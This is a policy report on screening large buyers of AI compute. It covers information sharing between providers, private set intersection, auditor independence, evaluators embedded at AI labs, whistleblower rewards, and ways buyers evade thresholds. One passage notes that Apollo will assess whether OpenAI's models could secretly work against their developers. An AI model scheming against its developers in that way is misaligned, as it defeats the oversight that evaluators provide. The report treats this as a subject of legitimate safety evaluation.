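Antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other, because companies that know each other's customers and prices can divide up the market. The danger is greater where few companies compete, and only a few can rent out 30,000 chips at once. Egan and Heim cite a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for compute, and suggest that Congress could protect such sharing by law.

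The precedent of sharing the internet addresses of hackers' servers applies only partly, because those addresses reveal little about anyone's business, while a customer's name and order size are valuable to competing providers. It would be safer for providers to share the customer's identity and the reason for concern but leave out prices and spare capacity.

With private set intersection, providers would reveal only the customers they have in common. In one version, two providers use the same method to turn each customer's tax number into a code, and each chooses a secret number. Suppose provider A chooses 3 and provider B chooses 5. A raises each of its codes to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. B does the same with the power of 5. They exchange results, and each then applies its own secret power to the other's numbers.

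| Provider | Customer | Code | After the provider's own secret power | After both secret powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alder | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A | Birch | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| A | Northmere | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| B | Northmere | 10 | 19 | 5 |
| B | Cedar | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Dune | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Northmere ends up as 5 on both lists because the order of the powers makes no difference, since (10^3)^5 and (10^5)^3 are both 10^15. When the providers compare the final columns, they find one match. A sees only the numbers 19, 2 and 4 from B's list and cannot work backwards to Cedar or Dune without knowing B's secret. With numbers this small, A could guess the secret in seconds, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

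The method protects a list of dozens of customers less well than a list of millions, because provider A could add every well-known AI developer to its own list and learn which of them provider B serves. Providers could prevent this by accepting only codes digitally signed by the customer or a public registry, so that A could not enter a company that had never applied to it.

A match also doesn't show how much compute the customer has in total. Cryptographers have extended the method to add up amounts without revealing each one, but with only two providers, each can work out the other's amount from the total. If A has sold Northmere 40% of the threshold and learns that the total is 80%, it knows that B sold the other 40%. To prevent this, the providers could send the total only to officials, or calculate only whether it is above the threshold.

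If the government already receives the names of all large customers, officials can compare the lists directly. Private set intersection is more useful for customers just below the threshold, whose names the government may have no right to collect.

### Keeping an investigation secret

US law forbids banks from telling customers that their transactions have been reported. In Britain, tipping off a suspect can lead to two years in prison. Cloud companies have no equivalent general duty. Many promise to notify customers when a government asks for their data, unless the law forbids it. Without a court order or a change in the law, Northmere might learn of a request for its records within days.

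Random checks can help conceal targeted investigations. If officials regularly request records on large buyers chosen by lottery, a buyer that hears of a request can't tell whether it is under suspicion. A provider could also tell only a few compliance staff about a request, and not the salespeople who regularly talk to the customer.

Cutting off a suspect's access also reveals the investigation. US investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so they can trace the money, though the bank doesn't have to agree. Leaving a suspect's compute access open is riskier, because a developer that keeps its cluster for another month may finish the model and copy it elsewhere. Officials would have to decide whether the extra evidence was worth that risk.

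### Providers that gain from their customers

Some cloud companies own part of the developers they serve, as well as depending on them for revenue. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If a suspension reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the owner of a 27% stake would lose $2.7 billion, in addition to any lost revenue.

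A provider that has invested in a customer may also know it better than an ordinary provider would, and would suffer if the customer caused a disaster. Officials should not treat what such a provider says about the customer as independent evidence, though a stake does not prove that the provider will hide anything. They could require providers to disclose their stakes in any customer they screen.

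Hiring an outside auditor only helps if the auditor is free to report bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment in Gujarat that preceded the one on inspections. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, but each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers kept this system for about half of the 473 plants in their sample. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent staff re-measure a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

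Under the old system, auditors knew how to take correct readings but lacked a reason to report them. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%, and many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

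The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the experiment how much each change contributed. All of the changes would be possible for compute. A government could assign auditors to data centres by lottery, pay them from a fee collected from every provider, and send its own staff to repeat some of the audits. In the Supermicro case, this would have made it harder for an alleged smuggler to get the "friendly" auditor. But repeating an audit would be more difficult than in Gujarat, because a factory is usually still polluting a week later, while a training run may be over.

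### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

There are so few frontier developers that outsiders can also work inside them permanently. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot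 veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of three access levels need permission to publish.

Having someone from METR work alongside an AI company's staff every day could reveal more than a visit by officials. That person has a fair chance of hearing about a large training run that the company has not declared, whereas an inspector would have to infer it from invoices. METR also does not need to catch the run in progress, because it can ask the engineers about it later.

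OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will get access to some models, source code, training data and researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The projects are brief, evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

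These evaluators study models and safeguards, which leaves out even more of what a spot-check team would need to examine. OpenAI's announced projects do not include adding up its compute contracts, tracing its investors or confirming that it has declared every training run. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

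Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Some of the nonprofit evaluators plan to use their own funding, which removes the financial conflict but leaves the company in control of access.

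The arrangements are also voluntary, and a shell company such as Northmere would never invite METR in.

### Government staff and expertise

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months for one set of questions about one company. At that level of effort, examining 30 buyers would take 60 people a full year. Ten such examinations a year would take 20 people, about 8% of BIS's 247 enforcement positions. Officials would not need to examine most buyers this closely, since many checks would go no further than reviewing invoices, but a team of two or three could do little more than review paperwork.

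Hiring is the harder problem. The team needs people who can trace owners and payments, and the Treasury already employs some. It also needs engineers who understand large clusters, and most of them work for the companies the team would check. An engineer who hopes to return to a cloud company may hesitate to accuse it of anything, so the government could bar staff from investigating a recent employer and from joining a company soon after investigating it.

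A regulator without its own expertise may rely on the industry's judgement, a form of regulatory capture. To guard against this, Egan and Heim propose seeking help from countries with experience of AI regulation, such as those in the EU, and setting up a working group on compute within an existing government advisory committee.

The debate over tracking chips shows why independent advice matters. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and possibly not feasible. At the end of November 2026, with Congress close to requiring it, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. The technology may have improved, and the software may be less secure than the system Nvidia had doubted. But officials who had accepted the industry's earlier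 view might have dropped the idea of tracking. The industry can also lobby against legislation. Eastland quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill on chip sales.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees may know things that neither their company nor an outside evaluator will report. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report such information. One model is the US practice of paying for tips about money laundering, under a law that Congress strengthened in 2022.

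The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report chip export violations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to set up a secure website for tips within 120 days of the bill becoming law. Someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting a violation.

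If an employee revealed that Northmere had a Chinese parent company and the government collected the maximum $700 million fine, the employee would receive between $70 million and $210 million. But the reward is a share of what the government collects, which could be nothing if the company has no assets. A 90-day training run might also be two-thirds complete before the 60-day limit required an investigation to begin. The bill covers only export violations, so it would not reward an engineer who reported an American company's undeclared training run.

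Protection from dismissal may matter more than money to people who talk to embedded evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Apollo's agreement also prevents it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

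The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but it still needed House approval. It is not among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as joining the defence bill in December. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

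## How buyers adapt and how enforcement can respond

Once officials start checking large compute buyers, some buyers will change how they obtain compute to avoid the checks. Egan and Heim expected this because bank customers had reacted similarly when the US government began enforcing its cash-reporting rules.

### Cash reporting and the Bank of Boston

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The government barely enforced the law for its first 15 years. By the end of 1984, the Treasury had fined only seven institutions, for a total of about $800,000, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a review for the Senate. A Treasury official admitted in 1980 that bank examiners had missed serious violations. Those violations generally came to light through other investigations.

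On 7 February 1985, the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was the largest any financial institution had received for breaking currency law (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but equaled only 0.04% of the unreported cash. Banks filed 68,218 reports of cash transactions in January 1985 and were filing more than 270,000 a month a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986).

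Publicity probably influenced other banks more than the fine did. Auditors at many other banks re-examined their books, and several major banks soon announced they had broken the rules too, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*. The Treasury opened reviews of 76 institutions in 1985, most of which had come forward voluntarily, and fined 11 of them a total of $5.1 million. GAO did not try to prove that enforcement caused the rise in reports, but Treasury and tax officials believed it had.

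The government was not ready for so many reports. Its processing centre could handle about 60,000 a month, and the backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. By then, investigators could not search any report that had arrived since October. If officials fined one large cloud company for careless screening, its competitors might send in a similar flood of reports for officials to read.

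Money launderers also adapted, by splitting large sums into transactions below $10,000, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim write that bank customers became more evasive after the Boston penalty. Some had probably started earlier, because three appeals courts had already ruled on structuring by June 1986. One upheld convictions, and the other two held that the practice was legal.

Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, though Egan and Heim date this to the PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Treasury then changed its rules on multiple transactions in one day and on verifying customers' identity, according to NASD, an association of securities dealers, which told its members about the changes. In 1994 the Supreme Court decided in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove a defendant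 knew structuring was illegal. The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, and Congress removed the requirement the same year.

Chip controls have already gone through a similar sequence, in which people found a way around a rule, officials noticed, and the government revised the rule.

| Rule | What weakened it | Revised rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 (1970) | Customers split their transactions | Congress makes structuring a crime (1986) | 16 years |
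| Structuring is a crime (1986) | Defendants argued that they did not know it was illegal | Prosecutors need to prove only an intent to evade the report (1994) | 8 years |
| Sales of advanced AI chips to China need a licence (2022) | Chinese companies rented the chips abroad | Supplying large amounts of remote access can also need a licence (2026) | 4 years |

The compute cycle was the fastest of the three, but four years is still long enough for 16 consecutive 90-day training runs.

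### Splitting orders between providers

A developer could avoid a check by dividing a training run into parallel pieces and placing them with different cloud companies, so that each piece is too small to trigger one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it, and none of the chip-export cases so far involved it.

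Splitting a run across sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the copies. With DiLoCo, one such method, sites can process up to 500 batches of data between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

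The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. On that trend, a run over *n* sites needs about *n*^0.195 times as much compute as a run at one site.

A buyer that split a run of 10^26 FLOP between two providers would therefore need 14% more compute, costing about $50 million at Heim and Egan's 2023 price. If providers had to report customers at 10^25 FLOP instead, the buyer would need 18 providers and 76% more compute, costing an extra $265 million or so. These figures are rough because the trend comes from much smaller runs. Still, a lower reporting threshold makes splitting more expensive and requires more providers, any of which might become suspicious.

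The sites still have to exchange updates, so a provider might notice regular bursts of data going to the same outside addresses. But these bursts are easy to miss. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues expect that developers could hide such patterns. Each provider also sees only its own part of the traffic, which is why matching customers across providers matters.

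Compute providers could report signs that a buyer is splitting orders, even well below the main threshold, as banks do with cash transactions. Banks must report suspected structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid reporting rules, from $5,000, half the cash-reporting threshold, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005). A law could also ban splitting an order to avoid a check.

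Such a law would have to depend on the buyer's intent. OpenAI rents from at least five cloud companies, and nobody suspects it of structuring. Under guidance from FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, examiners should look into the customer's history and not assume structuring. A compute official could likewise ask why a buyer chose several providers and whether it declared its total use to any of them.

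### Buying through intermediaries

Evidence of intermediaries is much stronger. Hao Global, the Texas shell company, bought chips with money from China, and prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company did the same with Supermicro's servers on a larger scale. These cases involved hardware, but a front company could rent compute for someone else in much the same way.

The buyer has to pay the intermediary. In the Taiwan case, prosecutors put the profit at about $287,000 per server. If each server held eight chips, that is about $36,000 per chip, enough to rent an H100 for ten months at $5 an hour. Some Chinese buyers were apparently willing to pay this much on top of the normal price, so a moderate fine would probably not put intermediaries out of business.

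An intermediary usually leaves a financial trace, such as a large payment from an unknown company shortly before each bill is due. It may also have too few engineers to use the compute it rents. Officials can find both signs by comparing the intermediary's accounts with its compute order.

The Treasury dealt with a similar problem in banks. From February 1989, anyone making a reportable cash transaction for another person had to name that person, according to the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines “Structuring”* (1989). A compute provider could require the same of its customers. The BIS rule of November 2026 already counts compute that a data centre supplies for a restricted company through an intermediary. An intermediary can still lie about its customer, but it is easier for prosecutors to prove a specific lie than to prove that the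 intermediary should have volunteered the truth.

### Renting abroad

According to MeriTalk, Senator Cantwell's November 2026 letter to the commerce secretary cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. US rules generally allowed this at the time, so the reports are evidence of avoidance but do not by themselves show that either company broke the law.

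These companies probably gave up little by renting abroad, because a data centre in Malaysia could offer the same chips as one in Texas. The rentals left ordinary records such as contracts, invoices and logins from China, but US officials had no routine access to a foreign data centre's customer files.

The November rule addresses this by requiring chip suppliers to ask about those customers. It covers companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The exception for recommender systems does not extend to systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A false claim to run a recommender system is therefore somewhat easier to disprove, because an official who finds a chatbot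 on the chips does not need to work out how much of the compute it used.

A Chinese company could try to spread its compute across many unconnected operators, staying under the limit of 12 million TPP with each. If the trend for split training runs holds, a 90-day run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would take more than 100 operators and about two and a half times the usual compute. Hiding the parent company behind an intermediary or moving the headquarters to another country would be simpler, and officials should expect to see more of both.

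Nobody can tell yet how well the rule works, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Owning chips instead of renting

A buyer that builds its own data centre has no cloud company to screen it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt cluster that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. A cluster one five-hundredth of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time. At Epoch AI's prices, its servers would cost about $300 million and its buildings about $180 million.

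Buying the chips costs more than the roughly $350 million that Heim and Egan estimated for renting a cluster for one run, but the owner can use them again. Many companies would therefore buy chips even if nobody screened cloud customers. Officials should not treat ownership as a warning sign, but they should look again at a company that cancels a cloud contract after receiving a request for information and then orders its own servers.

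Owned clusters are hard to hide completely. The cluster in this example would draw about 20 megawatts, roughly as much as 16,000 households, so an electricity company would know about it. The chip seller would have a delivery address, at least for the first buyer.

Governments can respond by requiring owners of large clusters to report them, as BIS proposed in 2024, and by comparing the reports with chip sales and electricity records. Egan and Heim thought extending their scheme to hardware sellers and in-house compute would probably require a new executive order. Covering a purely domestic developer may require a new law.

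### Training across scattered sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people or companies contribute chips, usually over the internet, and no organisation is in charge.

Distributed training is already common at the frontier. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, and Google did so for Gemini 1.5. Developers do this mainly because a power company may be unable to supply several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI calculates that a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt cluster over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. This would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most five days to a 100-day run.

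If a developer splits a run across several sites, an inspector who visits one of them would see only a small part of it. But the developer would still sign the contracts and coordinate the work, so officials could ask it for a list of all its sites. Threshold rules would then need to count compute by developer rather than by building.

Decentralised training is harder to check but happens on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. The largest active network it found, Templar, would have needed three and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

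Templar has since trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The standard estimate of training compute, six times parameters times tokens, gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/210 of 10^26. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that the model matches the performance of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

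The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion worth, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

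Decentralised training can pass a fixed compute threshold more easily than it can catch up with frontier training runs, which keep growing. If its compute grows 20-fold a year, a decentralised run would exceed 10^26 FLOP less than two years after Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of these networks could grow 50 to 5,000 times, so it is uncertain whether they will reach that level.

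Reinforcement learning may spread over small sites sooner than other stages of training. To train INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines on the internet generate attempts at problems. Generating these attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, and the machines doing it need to communicate relatively little. An inspection team that looks only for large clusters could easily miss this stage.

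For now, officials can usually find someone to question. Decentralised projects recruit contributors publicly, and no training network was fully decentralised as of 2025 (Kryś et al., 2025). A company that wanted to train in secret could not advertise for volunteers, so it would have to rent or buy the chips itself and leave a record with each supplier.

A network with no organisation behind it would be a more serious problem because nobody could answer questions or stop the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if such methods keep scaling. It cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

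Mueller's objection applies more strongly to governing all AI than to checking the largest buyers. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change where developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and large companies can adopt them too. Checks on large buyers should therefore still cover frontier models for the rest of this decade, but they will probably cover a shrinking share of the models just behind the frontier.

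### Telling evasion from ordinary change

Some buyers will drop below the threshold, or rise above it, without trying to evade oversight. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take a quarter of that in 2028. A developer using the methods available by then could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

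As AI companies serve more users, they use more compute for inference, so many will cross a threshold based on total compute use without training a larger model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. The number of developers above 10^26 FLOP is also likely to grow quickly.

Officials can look for avoidance by counting the buyers just below and just above the threshold. Suppose 12 buyers used between 80% and 100% of the threshold amount of compute last year, and only two used between 100% and 120%. If the threshold made no difference, the two groups would probably be about the same size, and 12 or more of the 14 buyers would fall in the lower group by chance less than 1% of the time. Similarly, in Gujarat, too many pollution readings just below the limit were a sign that auditors were misreporting.

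An official cannot tell from this count which of the 12 buyers are evading the threshold. Some may have trained a smaller model to avoid the paperwork, which is legal and may be what the government wanted. The official would need other evidence, such as an undisclosed second account, before accusing any of them.

### A review cycle

The Treasury could not judge its own enforcement in the 1980s because it did not collect the necessary figures. Three agencies examined 6,727 financial institutions in 1985 and found at least one violation at 1,103 of them. GAO could not determine how many institutions the other four agencies had examined or how many had violations. The Treasury also had no record of how often prosecutors used the reports.

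A compute team could avoid this by recording a few figures every quarter and reviewing its methods once a year.

| What the team measures | What a change could mean | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers just below and just above the threshold | Buyers are keeping their orders small | Visit some buyers below the threshold |
| Violations found in random and in targeted visits | The risk score no longer works | Change the score |
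| Large buyers found through tips but missing from the list | Buyers are using providers that do not report | Extend reporting to more providers |
| Days from a provider's report to an official's reply | Reports are arriving faster than staff can read them | Hire staff or simplify routine reports |
| Least compute used for a model with a dangerous capability | Training has become more efficient | Lower the threshold |

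Random visits can show that buyers have learned to avoid a high risk score. Take the earlier example of a team that visits the six highest-scoring buyers and six drawn at random from the other 24. In the first year, it finds two violators among the high scorers and none among the randomly drawn buyers. In the third year, it finds none among the high scorers and one among the randomly drawn buyers.

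The number of violations found has halved, but compliance may not have improved. Inspectors randomly visit only a quarter of the 24 buyers and detect 60% of violations at those they visit, so finding one violator suggests that there are six or seven in the group. This is weak evidence because even if the group contained only one violator, the team would have had a 15% chance of finding it. Officials should combine several years of random visits before replacing the score, but they can immediately check other buyers that resemble the violator they found.

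### When to move the threshold

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1970, when it would have bought two Corvettes, according to Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that most reports are now filed only because a transaction crossed this line. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed the head of FinCEN to raise the threshold, and she said that the Treasury may do so (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*).

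Inflation is a reason to raise the cash threshold. Growth in ordinary use is likewise a reason to raise a compute threshold, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

Two compute thresholds would make it easier to respond to changes in who buys compute and in which models are dangerous. Providers could report customers above the lower threshold, and officials could visit those above the higher one. If more companies buy compute for harmless purposes, officials can raise the visiting threshold and still receive reports on the buyers they no longer visit. If tests show that smaller models have become dangerous, officials can lower both thresholds.

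Temporarily lowering a reporting threshold can test whether the usual one misses risky buyers. From March to September 2026, FinCEN required some money services businesses near the US border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*. A compute team could lower its own threshold for six months in one country or for one type of provider. If the additional buyers reported proved harmless, the team could let the change expire.

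When officials should stop relying on individual visits depends partly on the penalty. Under US export law, the maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction. If a violator gains as much as the contract is worth, that penalty deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%. If a visit detects 60% of violations, officials would need to visit more than 83% of buyers every year to reach that level, so a team that makes 30 visits a year could cover about 36 buyers.

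At 300 buyers, the same team would visit only one in ten each year, and a violator's chance of detection would be 6%. To deter violations, the penalty would then have to be about 17 times the gain. Losing access to advanced chips might be that costly for a large developer, but a fine under current export law would not be. With so many buyers, officials would do better to have most of their staff audit providers' screening and test workload classifiers on the providers' clusters. They could reserve visits for the largest buyers, buyers about whom they have a specific lead, and a small random sample.

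### Moving to another country

Strict checks may drive buyers to countries without them. Egan and Heim warned that if the US acted alone, customers who value privacy highly might leave American providers, which could weaken the country's lead in compute. The government would then see less of what those customers do. Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia shows how readily buyers can go abroad when the chips they want are available there.

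Most honest buyers have little reason to move because of a spot check. A visit that occupied ten employees for two weeks and cost $200,000 would be less than 0.1% of a $350 million contract. Fear of losing trade secrets could matter more, so officials would need to show that they can protect what they learn. Buyers with something to hide have much more reason to leave, so even a few departures could include many of the violators.

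A buyer that moves abroad still needs chips, and the best ones are subject to US export rules. Egan and Heim suggest that the US could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to follow a common scheme. The November rule already does something similar by making it hard for foreign data centres to buy advanced chips if they will not provide information about their customers.

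This leverage is strongest over data centres that want to expand. An operator that already has enough chips can refuse to cooperate for several years before it needs new ones. The rule also targets only customers linked to certain countries, so an American developer would not trigger it by moving an undeclared training run to Malaysia.

Officials also have to anticipate where buyers will go next. BIS now requires a licence for five countries because of the risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add more. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have made it unnecessary to keep adding countries by requiring a licence for every destination, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and has now rescinded it. A short list burdens trade less, but smugglers can ship through countries that are not on it. Some of the servers in the Taiwan case left through Japan,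 a close US ally that is not listed.

If allied countries adopted similar rules, buyers would have fewer places to go to avoid them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, gives its members common standards against money laundering. It also names countries that fall short, so that banks elsewhere examine customers from those countries more closely. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for compute. They would start with countries that have many data centres, such as those in Europe, which hosts about a quarter of the world's total.

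The banking standards also show how weak an agreement can be in practice. Almost half of the firms that replied in the *Global Shell Games* experiment did not ask for proper identification, despite international rules requiring it. A common rule on compute would be easier to enforce, because allied governments can act through the few companies that supply most of the advanced chips. That advantage will shrink if Huawei and other Chinese chip makers can supply foreign data centres with enough chips to train frontier models.
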